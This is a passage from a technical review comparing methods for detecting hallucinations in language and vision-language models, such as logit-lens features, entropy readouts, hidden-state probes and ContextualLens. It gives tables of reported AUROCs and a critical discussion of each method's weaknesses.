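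The choice of classifier also affects detection. A random forest works well with a few hundred features that are individually informative, such as the entropy at the last layer. It is less suited to hidden states, where many coordinates can each carry a small part of the signal. Suppose 100 coordinates vary independently and normally, each with a mean 0.2 standard deviations higher for wrong answers than for right ones. One coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.56, the sum of ten gives 0.67, and the sum of all 100 gives 0.92.

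A linear probe can compute the sum of 100 coordinates directly. A decision tree splits on one coordinate at a time, and *LLM Microscope* limited the trees for hidden states to ten levels, so each tree used at most ten coordinates to classify an answer. Combining the votes of 300 trees makes use of more coordinates, but less efficiently than a weighted sum. A regularised linear probe on the same vectors would have been a stronger baseline.

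The results also differ when measured by accuracy instead of AUROC, with the hidden states winning six of the 12 comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the hidden-state classifier was more accurate than the lens classifier (0.782 against 0.751) even though its AUROC was lower (0.774 against 0.826). The hidden-state classifier's AUROC was below its accuracy for every model and dataset, while the lens classifier's AUROC was below its accuracy only once.

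One possible cause is that the hidden-state AUROCs came from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores. Each AUROC would then be the average of the share of wrong answers caught and the share of right answers passed, and would usually understate how well the classifier ranks answers. The published figures fit this explanation but can't confirm it. Whether or not it is correct, the large AUROC gaps for models such as Gemma probably exaggerate the difference between the two sets of features.

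*LLM Microscope* also tested whether the earlier layers add information to the final one. When the random forest had features from every layer, it relied most on the last layer's entropy and cross-entropy, and more generally on features from the last five or so layers. Top-p presence hardly mattered. Yet classifiers that used only the earlier layers had a higher AUROC than those that used only the last layer, for all six models and both datasets.

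These findings are compatible, since the last layer may have the best individual features while the earlier layers are more useful together. But in a 32-layer model, the earlier-layer classifier had 217 features per position and the last-layer classifier had seven. Some of the earlier-layer classifier's advantage could come from combining many noisy measurements of the same confidence, rather than from signs of error that appear only in the middle layers.

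### Entropy from three readouts

Yang and colleagues developed TriLens, a method based on the entropies of the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. They tested it with Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on four datasets, for a total of 12 model–dataset pairs. HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0 and HotpotQA are based on supporting text, while the TriviaQA questions came without any. Each dataset had about 10,000 teacher-forced examples, half labelled correct and half hallucinated.

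Yang and colleagues compared TriLens with two main trained baselines. SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) feeds hidden states to a small neural network. ICR Probe (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) computes one number per layer from how the residual stream changes at that layer, then classifies the resulting sequence. TriLens uses a neural network with the same hidden layers as ICR Probe's. Yang and colleagues also tested untrained scores, including perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of a text, and output entropy averaged over the text. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the three models.

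| Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD 2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| ICR Probe | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| SAPLMA | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Average output entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

TriLens beat ICR Probe on all 12 pairs, by 0.121 on average, and had the highest score of any method on 11. On the remaining pair, Qwen2.5 7B with TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.830 and TriLens 0.810. The standard deviations across five random seeds were at most about 0.005, so chance differences in training can't explain gaps of this size. Logistic regression on the same entropies also beat ICR Probe on every pair, so beating it didn't require TriLens's neural network.

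TriLens has an advantage over SAPLMA similar to the one in *LLM Microscope*, because it uses every layer while SAPLMA uses hidden states from selected layers. ICR Probe is a closer match because it also covers every layer, but it uses one number per layer while TriLens uses three. Neither comparison includes a well-regularised probe on the hidden states of all layers.

### Which readouts matter

Yang and colleagues ran more informative comparisons among the entropy features. They used the same linear classifier each time and changed only where in each layer they read the entropy. The averages cover all 12 pairs.

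| Entropies at each layer | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Residual stream only | 0.814 |
| Residual stream, plus the state between the attention and feed-forward blocks | 0.833 |
| Residual stream, plus the sum of the two blocks' outputs | 0.860 |
| Residual stream, plus each block's output separately | 0.878 |

Repeating the residual-stream entropies three times, to match the number of inputs in the last row, left the score at 0.814. The separate block outputs therefore add information missing from the residual stream's entropy, which is a very lossy summary.

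In a related test with the neural network, Yang and colleagues reduced the three entropies at each layer to one number using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of features that vary most. The average score was about 0.853, compared with 0.817 for the residual stream alone and 0.869 for all three readouts. The compressed features thus kept roughly 70 per cent of the improvement with no more inputs than the residual stream had.

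The neural-network figures need some caution because, unlike the linear results, they are not consistent throughout the paper. Residual-stream entropy averages 0.817 in these tests but about 0.868 in a separate ablation with the same kind of network. The full TriLens features, which combine all three readouts, average 0.869 in one set of results and 0.909 in the other. They beat residual-stream entropy on average in both sets, but the size of the gain depends on details that the paper doesn't explain.

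Yang and colleagues argue that the two blocks may conflict when a model hallucinates, but adding their direct measure of this conflict to the entropies raised the score by only 0.001 on average. The entropies might already capture the effect of such conflicts. Still, the results are better evidence that reading the blocks separately works than that conflict is the reason it works.

### One layer or all of them?

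Yang and colleagues also reported the best single layer for residual-stream entropy on each pair, and the results varied widely. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B. The all-layer columns use the linear classifier.

| Dataset | Best single layer | AUROC of that layer | Residual entropy, all layers | All three readouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 11th | 0.727 | 0.825 | 0.873 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 12th | 0.754 | 0.825 | 0.881 |
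| HotpotQA | 32nd (last) | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.925 |
| TriviaQA | 32nd (last) | 0.834 | 0.839 | 0.870 |

On TriviaQA, adding the residual-stream entropies of the 31 earlier layers to that of the last layer raised the score by only 0.005. The last layer's residual stream produces the model's ordinary output, so most of the signal in these entropies was available without projecting a middle layer. But on HaluEval, adding the other layers raised the best single layer's score by almost 0.10.

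The average output entropy baseline scored only 0.593 for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. It also comes from the last layer, so how a detector uses the output distribution can evidently matter more than whether it uses earlier layers as well. A weak output baseline can make middle layers look more useful than they are.

For Gemma, the best layers for HaluEval and SQuAD 2.0 were the second and third of 42. The model has done little processing by then, so these readings are less likely to reflect a failure to recall a fact. They may reflect the wording of the supplied answers.

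### Comparing layers with each other

Yang and colleagues also trained the same classifiers on each layer's divergence from the final layer, which Chuang and colleagues used to choose a layer for decoding. With the neural network on Llama 3 8B, TriLens scored higher than the divergence on all four datasets, with 0.914 against 0.762 on HaluEval, 0.916 against 0.854 on SQuAD 2.0, 0.943 against 0.893 on HotpotQA and 0.886 against 0.868 on TriviaQA. Combining the two sets of features changed TriLens's average score by less than 0.001.

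Some of this gap arises because TriLens used entropy from three places per layer, while the divergence used only the residual stream. A fairer comparison uses entropy from the residual stream alone, which averaged 0.840 over the four datasets with the linear classifier, against 0.762 for the divergence and 0.887 for all three readouts. On TriviaQA, residual-stream entropy and the divergence tied at 0.838.

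The divergence did worst on HaluEval, at 0.679 with the linear classifier. Yang and colleagues attribute this to early agreement between the layers. If the middle layers already make the same prediction as the last layer, the divergence is close to zero for both correct and hallucinated answers, but the entropies can still differ.

### Answers based on retrieved documents

Sun and colleagues studied a different kind of error. Their models had accurate documents to work from, and a response counted as a hallucination if it contradicted the documents or wasn't supported by them. For Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, a human-labelled dataset, the parametric knowledge score (PKS) was higher on average for hallucinated responses, especially in later layers.

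The ReDeEP detector combines PKS with a measure of how closely the response follows the document. For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block), it selects the 10 per cent of document tokens that receive the most attention. It then computes the cosine similarity between the average final hidden state of those tokens and the final hidden state of the token being generated. This external context score was lower for hallucinated responses in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads. ReDeEP sums the PKS of selected layers and the context scores of selected heads, weights each sum, and subtracts the second from the first.

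The token version of ReDeEP scores individual tokens and averages the scores. The chunk version compares passages of text and uses a separate embedding model for the context score. The table gives AUROCs for both versions and for the strongest baseline of each kind on RAGTruth and Dolly. Dolly includes summarisation and question-answering tasks.

| Model and dataset | ReDeEP, token | ReDeEP, chunk | Best hidden-state baseline | Best other baseline |
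|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, RAGTruth | 0.733 | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.729 |
| Llama 2 13B, RAGTruth | 0.818 | 0.824 | 0.809 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3 8B, RAGTruth | 0.752 | 0.729 | 0.709 | 0.702 |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.688 | 0.795 | 0.679 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 13B, Dolly | 0.723 | 0.842 | 0.721 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 0.670 | 0.735 | 0.661 | 0.704 |

The chunk version outperformed the baselines in all six rows, but its lead over the strongest one was less than 0.02 on RAGTruth. Its gains were larger on Dolly, where the token version did worse than at least one baseline for two of the three models. Much of the improvement on Dolly therefore came from handling the text in chunks. On both datasets, three of the baselines have identical scores to four decimal places for Llama 2 7B and 13B, which suggests a copying error. They weren't the strongest baselines for the 13B model, so correcting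 their scores probably wouldn't change the table's comparisons.

These results show that PKS can be part of a useful detector for unfaithful answers, but not how well vocabulary projection works by itself, because the detector also uses the context score, which doesn't involve projecting onto the vocabulary.

Sun and colleagues tested the two mechanisms separately by intervening in the model. In one test they added noise to the attention scores of heads that tend to copy text, and in the other they amplified the feed-forward blocks linked to hallucination. Both changes raised the model's loss on truthful responses more than the same changes to other heads and blocks did. The selected components therefore matter for producing those responses, but a higher loss on truthful text doesn't show that the model would hallucinate.

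### Statements with only two possible answers

In a 2026 conference paper published without peer review, Lee and Yoshinaga asked six models whether statements were true or false. Their classifier used logits for six groups of words, such as "True" and "Incorrect", from the first layer up to a chosen one. They compared it with SAPLMA, using the same neural-network design for both and testing on a subject left out of training. This comparison is better controlled than most, although SAPLMA again used only its best layer. The table gives accuracies because the paper doesn't report AUROC.

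| Model | Model's own answer | Logit features | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.508 | 0.739 | 0.750 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.819 | 0.864 | 0.867 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.905 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.829 | 0.865 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.913 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.891 | 0.899 | 0.908 |

The logit features scored 0.002 higher than SAPLMA on one model and 0.003 to 0.020 lower on the other five. These deficits are small for such a compact set of features, but the results don't suggest that projection improves accuracy, even though the logit features covered many layers and the hidden states came from only one.

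The labels here record whether the statement is true, not whether the model's answer is correct. A classifier can do well on them by repeating the model's answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the logit features were 0.7 percentage points more accurate than that answer, a difference of about 43 of the 6,084 statements. The gain was at most 4.5 points for every model except the smallest.

Llama 3.2 1B answered at chance, but a classifier using its logits reached an accuracy of 0.739. The model may represent whether a statement is true but fail to use that information when answering. Alternatively, it may be biased toward answering "True". Lee and Yoshinaga found that affirmative words tend to rise earlier than negative ones in all the models, whether or not the statement is true. If a model answers "True" too often, a classifier can correct many of its answers just by requiring a larger lead for "True".

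They also compared the layer-by-layer ranks for right and wrong answers in Llama 3.2 3B. When the model was right, its chosen group of words ranked well above the opposing group. When it was wrong, the gap was narrower on average and the opposing group's rank varied more. This matches the intuition that a model is less certain when it is wrong, but these averages don't show how many confident errors the classifier missed.

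### How much does the ordinary output reveal?

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested how well a detector works using only the last layer's output. Their detector, LOS-Net, uses the top 1,000 probabilities at every position in the response, plus the emitted token's probability and rank.

The experiments used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three kinds of questions: HotpotQA without its supporting passages, the sentiment of IMDB film reviews, and the roles actors played in films. The labels record whether the model's response was correct. The next table compares four detectors by AUROC. The simple scores are the average, minimum or maximum of the emitted tokens' probabilities or logits, and require no training. The third column shows results for a small transformer trained on only the emitted tokens' probabilities and ranks.

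| Model and questions | Best simple score | Emitted tokens only | LOS-Net | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, film roles | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3, HotpotQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3, IMDB | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3, film roles | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

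LOS-Net did about as well as the hidden-state probe in most cases and clearly better on IMDB. The probe was clearly better only for Llama 3 on HotpotQA. In all six cases, LOS-Net also beat semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

The detector performed almost as well with only a small part of the distribution. For Mistral on HotpotQA, reducing the 1,000 probabilities to the top ten lowered the AUROC only from 0.729 to 0.718, because those ten held about 99.5 per cent of the probability on average.

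This weakens the case for projecting middle layers, but doesn't refute it. LOS-Net takes the whole response as input, whereas a typical probe takes one hidden state, so the extra positions may make up for the missing layers. *LLM Microscope* found that earlier layers beat the last one, but it used simple features rather than a detector as powerful as LOS-Net. A stricter test would give the same transformer every position, first with the output distributions alone and then with projections from the earlier layers added.

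### Scores close to chance

Several vocabulary-space scores failed almost completely, sometimes on data where other features worked well. Some of the clearest failures came from one of the simplest scores, the highest probability of any emitted token in the response. For Mistral, it gave AUROCs of 0.50, 0.48 and 0.51 on the three datasets of Bar-Shalom and colleagues. This is unsurprising because almost any response, right or wrong, contains at least one highly predictable token.

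Averaging over tokens helped only somewhat. On IMDB, Mistral's mean token probability scored 0.54 and its mean logit 0.57. The output clearly contained a strong signal that these averages did not capture, since LOS-Net reached 0.95 with the same output distributions, and the transformer given only the emitted tokens' probabilities and ranks reached 0.90.

It is less clear what that signal was. IMDB reviews have only two possible sentiments, and a model may be wrong more often when it predicts one than the other. A trained detector could learn to recognise the error-prone prediction from its typical probabilities, without any evidence about the individual review. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also found that LOS-Net didn't beat the simpler probability scores when they applied it to new hallucination data without retraining, so what it learns is at least partly specific to the model and task.

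Perplexity did badly on supplied answers. Yang and colleagues found that it scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on HaluEval for all three models, and about 0.53 on SQuAD 2.0 for Gemma and Qwen. Sun and colleagues measured 0.509 for Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth. Hallucinated answers in these datasets were therefore hardly less probable under the models than correct ones. A better lens could not fix this, because perplexity is computed from the final layer, where the model itself projects onto the vocabulary. Only a different summary of the distributions or a different source of information could help.

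Projections from the middle layers can fail as well. In *LLM Microscope*, PKS from all layers gave AUROCs of 0.715 to 0.768 on TriviaQA, but only 0.537 to 0.555 on MMLU for the five models tested. Three of the five MMLU scores were better than chance by a statistically significant margin. On MMLU, the PKS classifier's accuracy never exceeded that of always guessing the more common label by more than 0.001.

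*LLM Microscope* suggests that PKS may work only for open questions. On MMLU, the model must answer with one of four letters. If the feed-forward blocks changed the vocabulary distribution by similar amounts whichever letter the model chose, PKS would be similar for right and wrong answers.

For Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU, PKS scored 0.541, which is near chance, while the entropy, rank and related features scored 0.939. Both used the logit lens on the same model and questions, so the projections contained useful information that PKS did not capture.

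## Why can a hallucinated answer look like a correct one?

A projected distribution gives the probability of each token at a hidden state. Whether the most probable token is the right answer depends on the question and on the world, which the distribution doesn't describe. Ranks, entropies and divergences can therefore reveal an error only if the model produces it differently from a correct answer, for instance with less confidence or in later layers. Many errors differ like this, but an error that the model recalls as readily as a fact may not.

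### A wrong answer with the scores of a right one

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) use Barack Obama and Chicago as an example. The two names often occur together, so a model can learn to favour "Chicago" after "Obama" whatever the question is. They treat Chicago as the correct completion of "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and as a hallucination after "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The first completion is actually wrong too, since Obama studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts, and taught law in Chicago.

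To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, and Obama's name adds 7 to the logit of "Chicago" and 2 to the logits of "Honolulu" and "New York". In a prompt about where he taught law, the other words add 1 to "New York", a city with several law schools. In a prompt about where he was born, they add 1 to "Honolulu", because the model has learned his birthplace only weakly. For comparison, the table includes Brenda Johnston, Cheang and colleagues' example of a person the model has no information about.

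| Prompt | Logits (Chicago, Honolulu, New York) | Answer | Probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama taught law in | 7, 2, 3 | Chicago (right) | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Obama was born in | 7, 3, 2 | Chicago (wrong) | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Brenda Johnston was born in | 1, 0, 2 | New York (a guess) | 0.67 | 0.83 |

"Chicago" has the same rank, probability and cross-entropy under both Obama prompts, and the two distributions have the same entropy. If the contributions are also added in the same layers, these features match at every layer. A detector that uses only these features must therefore classify both answers the same way, although it could easily flag the guess about Brenda Johnston. The model would answer "Honolulu" only if the words about birth added more than 5 to the logit for "Honolulu" instead of 1.

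A hidden-state probe can use more information, because the hidden state can also encode that the question is about a birthplace. The probe could learn that the model makes more mistakes about birthplaces than about workplaces. That would help on average, but it wouldn't show that Chicago is wrong for Obama in particular. The probe could detect that only if the hidden state contained some information about his birthplace that the model doesn't use in its answer.

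The scores match here because the numbers were chosen to make them match. In a real model, the true answer often gets some support too, and strong support for it lowers the model's confidence in the wrong answer. The argument shows that confident errors can look like correct answers, but experiments are needed to measure how often they do.

### Two steps at which recall can fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, examined factual errors using about 80,000 fill-in prompts such as "The capital city of France is". They start from an account in which a model recalls a fact in two steps. Feed-forward blocks first add attributes of the subject to its hidden state, and attention in later layers then selects the attribute needed to complete the prompt.

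To find out which step had failed, they applied the logit lens to the feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token and recorded the best rank the true answer reached at any layer. If the answer never entered the top 1 per cent of the vocabulary, they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning the model hadn't retrieved enough about the subject. If it did, they called the error an extraction failure, meaning the model had retrieved the answer but hadn't selected it. The true answer entered the top 1 per cent for the vast majority of prompts that the models answered correctly.

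| Model | Accuracy | Errors from enrichment | Errors from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The rule probably overstates extraction failures, because the true answer could enter the top 1 per cent by chance at any layer. A token with random, independent ranks at 28 layers, the number in GPT-J, would do so at least once in 1 − 0.99²⁸ ≈ 25 per cent of cases. GPT-J's 32.7 per cent isn't far above that, although the real chance rate is probably lower than 25 per cent because ranks at neighbouring layers aren't independent. The classification also depends on which token position is read. Jiang and colleagues, who read the last prompt token, attributed most of Llama 2's errors to failed recall. An answer that is present at the subject's position but never reaches the last token would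 count as failed recall in their analysis and as failed extraction in this one.

Yu and colleagues also tested the two steps by intervening on the model. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, kept the cases where this made the model prefer the true answer, and swapped individual block outputs between the noisy and original runs. Feed-forward outputs in the lower layers had the largest effect on enrichment failures, and attention outputs in the upper layers had the largest effect on extraction failures.

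They then fine-tuned the models to raise the right answer in projected feed-forward outputs and to favour it over the wrong one in projected attention outputs. On Natural Questions, a dataset of Google search queries, Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6 per cent of reworded versions of questions it had got wrong, compared with 41.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It also kept more of its earlier correct answers (95.5 against 82.3 per cent). These results suggest that the two steps are not just an artefact of the lens.

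The extraction failures resemble the Obama example. Yu and colleagues measured the association between a subject and an answer as the inner product of their input embeddings. On average, the model's wrong answer was more strongly associated with the subject than the right answer was. The averages were 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one in extraction failures, and 0.81 and 0.47 in enrichment failures.

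But confidence in these errors wasn't especially high. The average entropy of the next-token distribution was 4.76 for extraction failures and 4.54 for enrichment failures. (The paper describes enrichment failures as less certain, which contradicts these figures.) If the unit is nats, an entropy of 4.76 corresponds to an even spread over about 117 tokens. Part of this spread may come from the prompts, which a model could continue with "a" or "the" as well as with a name. Without the same average for correct answers, we can't tell whether the errors differed from them. The study is good evidence that misleading associations cause errors, but it doesn't show that the resulting scores look like those of correct answers.

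### Errors that rely on the subject

Cheang and colleagues tested that directly on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They sorted the wrong answers by how much each depended on the subject of the question. For each answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the output distribution changed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. They called an error an associated hallucination if the divergence was larger than the average for correct answers, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

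Llama 3 gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, and Mistral's counts were similar. The researchers tested how well five detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. Each test set had 200 errors and 200 correct answers, and the AUROCs are averages over five random splits. Popularity is the subject's average monthly Wikipedia page views.

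| Detector | Llama 3, associated | Llama 3, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject's popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

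Answer probability, the only vocabulary-space feature in the table, worked well on unassociated hallucinations but failed on associated ones. Output entropy was likewise low for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much higher for unassociated ones.

The hidden states help explain this. At layer 25 of Llama 3, the last-token states had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 among unassociated hallucinations. When the subject contributes little, the state mainly reflects the wording of the prompt, so states for different subjects stay similar and form a cluster that a probe can find. In a two-dimensional plot of the states, that cluster was separate, while the associated hallucinations were mixed in with the correct answers.

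A good overall AUROC can hide this failure. When a fixed score is tested on a mixture of errors, its AUROC is the average of the values for each kind of error, weighted by their shares. Answer probability would therefore score 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86 ≈ 0.80 on all of Llama 3's errors, even though it does no better than guessing on the 16 per cent that were associated hallucinations.

Associated hallucinations make up a larger share of errors when the subject is well known. In the most popular of three groups of subjects, Llama 3 answered 52 per cent of questions correctly, and 14 per cent of its answers were associated hallucinations, which amounts to 29 per cent of its errors. In the least popular group, they were about 1 per cent of its errors. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, tests on obscure ones will make these detectors look better than they are in use.

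The result follows partly from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Blocking the subject changes the output most when the subject had moved a lot of probability to particular tokens, so a large divergence tends to select confident errors. Answer probability should therefore have trouble separating these errors from facts. The researchers acknowledge that their labels make the strong effect of attention unsurprising. But they point to separate interventions on the hidden states of the subject and of the last token, which also affected correct answers and associated hallucinations similarly.

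The definition doesn't determine how well a probe will do. The last-token probe reached 0.69 on Llama 3's associated hallucinations, which is too weak to rely on but clearly better than chance. The hidden states therefore contain some information about these errors that isn't in the answer's probability.

Cheang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to decline questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations and to keep answering those it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82 per cent of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations, but it treated associated hallucinations much like correct answers, declining 28 per cent of the questions that had led to the former and 29.5 per cent of those that had led to the latter. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that group only to 33 per cent.

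### Hidden states that carry an error signal

Other researchers had found clearer differences between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. In *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, Duan, Yang and Tam (2024) reported that the hidden states of LLaMA models differ when they process a genuine answer and a fabricated one. Orgad and colleagues showed how much the choice of token matters. They trained linear probes on answers from four models and compared the probes with scores from the ordinary output. The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The logit scores are the mean or minimum logit of the emitted tokens, over the whole response or only the answer.

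| Model and dataset | Best logit score | Probe at last token | Probe at answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral, WinoBias | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, Math | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3, WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3, Math | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The probe at the answer token did best in every row. Its lead over the logit scores was only 0.04 for Llama 3 on TriviaQA, but more than 0.3 for both models on WinoBias. WinoBias asks which of two people a pronoun refers to, in sentences that either fit or contradict stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. A model that follows the stereotype makes a mistake much like the one about Obama, in that a strong association overrides the details of the sentence. The probe could detect these errors from the hidden states even though the output scores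 barely revealed them.

Stereotypes could also explain the WinoBias result. If a model usually follows stereotypes, most of its errors will be on sentences that contradict them. A probe could then reach a high AUROC by recognising those sentences, without any information about who the pronoun refers to. Such a probe would still be useful for detecting errors on that dataset, but its success wouldn't mean that the model encodes the correct answer.

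Orgad and colleagues also report that probes can distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question, sometimes even when the model consistently generates a wrong one. This is stronger evidence because a probe can't separate answers to the same question by learning which questions are hard. It suggests that the hidden state at a candidate answer contains some information about how well the answer fits, beyond how likely the model is to produce it.

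Orgad and colleagues' findings conflict less with those of Cheang and colleagues than the titles suggest. Cheang and colleagues tested a probe on the last token at the last layer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results at the answer token, with a layer chosen on validation data. On TriviaQA, moving the probe from the end of the question to the answer raised Mistral's AUROC from 0.76 to 0.85. The 0.69 for associated hallucinations may therefore understate what hidden states contain. However, Orgad and colleagues' scores may overstate how well a probe detects confident errors, because they also include guesses, which are easier to detect. Settling the question would require running the answer-token probe on associated hallucinations alone.

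The logit scores in the table come from the last layer and reduce each response to a single number, so this comparison doesn't show that projecting middle layers fails. A classifier that uses ranks and entropies from every layer might close some of the gap.

### Answers that aren't a single token

Projection scores one token at a time, so an uncertain answer can look confident when it spans several tokens. Suppose a model gives "New York" a probability of 0.5 and "New Delhi" 0.45, and both begin with the token "New". The projection at the end of the prompt gives "New" a probability of at least 0.95, so the entropy is low. The uncertainty appears only at the next position, where the probability is split between "York" and "Delhi". A detector that uses only the first position gets the same confident distribution whichever city the model names.

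Shared tokens can also make the labels wrong. Yu and colleagues count an answer as correct if the predicted token is a prefix of the true answer. If the true answer is "New York", they would count "New" as correct even if the model would have continued with "Delhi". They filtered the data to facts with a single correct answer, but that doesn't prevent a wrong answer from starting with the same token as the correct one.

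Paraphrases can make a correct answer look uncertain. If a model puts all its probability on the United States as the answer, but splits it equally between starting with "United" and starting with "America", the entropy is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. A confident error with only one common wording would have an entropy near 0, so ranking answers by entropy would make the correct answer look more suspect than the error.

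Some papers avoid the question of which token to follow by using the correct answer. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, define a truth margin at each layer:

truth margin_ℓ = z_ℓ(correct token) − the largest z_ℓ of any other token

For open questions, they use the first content token of the reference answer. When several answers are acceptable, they compute the margin for each and keep the largest. They acknowledge that this leaves some ambiguity when an answer has several tokens.

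The margin is useful for studying where in a network the right answer begins to lead, but it can't serve as a detector because its formula already contains the label. If the answer is one token and the model always emits its top choice, the margin at the last layer is positive exactly when the answer is correct, so its AUROC must be 1. Mann and colleagues report only 0.63 to 0.72 for yes-or-no questions, so they presumably read an earlier layer or a different form of the word, such as "yes" instead of "Yes".

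Without a reference answer, a user could replace the correct token in the formula with the model's own top choice. The formula then gives the top token's lead over the next one. This lead measures the model's confidence, but it is never negative, so its sign no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Questions about images

Vision-language models provide a clearer test because the right answer is in the input. These models divide an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector, and process the vectors along with the text tokens. Researchers know what the image contains, so they can check whether the hidden states represent it even when the model gives a wrong answer.

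One detection method applies the logit lens to every image patch and takes the highest probability of the answer token across all patches and layers. Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2025) show in *Beyond Logit Lens* why this can fail. If a model answers that a person's hair is green when only the jacket is, "green" can still get a high probability and the answer passes, because the method tests whether the colour is present but not what it belongs to.

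Their alternative, ContextualLens, averages the hidden states of the answer tokens at one layer and computes the cosine similarity between that average and the hidden state of each image patch, without using the unembedding matrix. The highest similarity is the score. By the middle layers, the state for "green" also reflects the words around it, so it should match a patch of green hair better than a patch of green jacket.

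The table gives the mean average precision of Qwen2-VL 7B on 250 test questions per category. This metric summarises precision over all thresholds. Its chance level, unlike that of AUROC, depends on the share of answers in each class, so the random column gives the baseline for each row.

| Question type | Random | Logit lens | Output probability | ContextualLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 0.812 | 0.830 | 0.839 | 0.911 |
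| Comparison | 0.548 | 0.558 | 0.567 | 0.685 |
| Spatial relation | 0.592 | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Action | 0.604 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| Text in the image | 0.740 | 0.793 | 0.860 | 0.871 |
| Environment | 0.600 | 0.465 | 0.633 | 0.682 |
| Count | 0.804 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.889 |

The logit lens performed close to chance on attributes, comparisons and spatial relations, as it did with the other model, InternLM-XComposer2-VL. ContextualLens did better on all three, most clearly on comparisons. Phukan and colleagues attribute part of the logit lens's weakness on actions and text to names and phrases that span several tokens. Output probability worked best for counting, because an image patch that shows a car has little in common with the word "two".

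This is strong evidence against searching image patches for the answer token, but weaker evidence against vocabulary projection in general. Output probability also comes from applying the unembedding matrix, in this case to the answer's own position at the last layer, and it beat the patch search in every category for Qwen2-VL. For spatial relations in InternLM, it tied with ContextualLens at 0.755. ContextualLens also used some labelled data, because the researchers chose its layers on 250 validation questions per category. When they chose layers for InternLM using only the other categories, the results barely changed except for text in images, which fell from 0.772 to 0.744.

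Mann and colleagues compared output scores with hidden-state probes on questions about whether an image contains a given object. They used the adversarial part of POPE, a benchmark that asks about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown. It might ask about a chair when the photograph shows a dining table but no chair. These associations play the same role as the one between Obama and Chicago. The table gives each method's AUROC for predicting whether the model's answer is correct.

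| Model | Entropy of the output | Confidence in the answer | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.502 | 0.541 | 0.956 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 0.521 | 0.554 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.508 | 0.532 | 0.971 |

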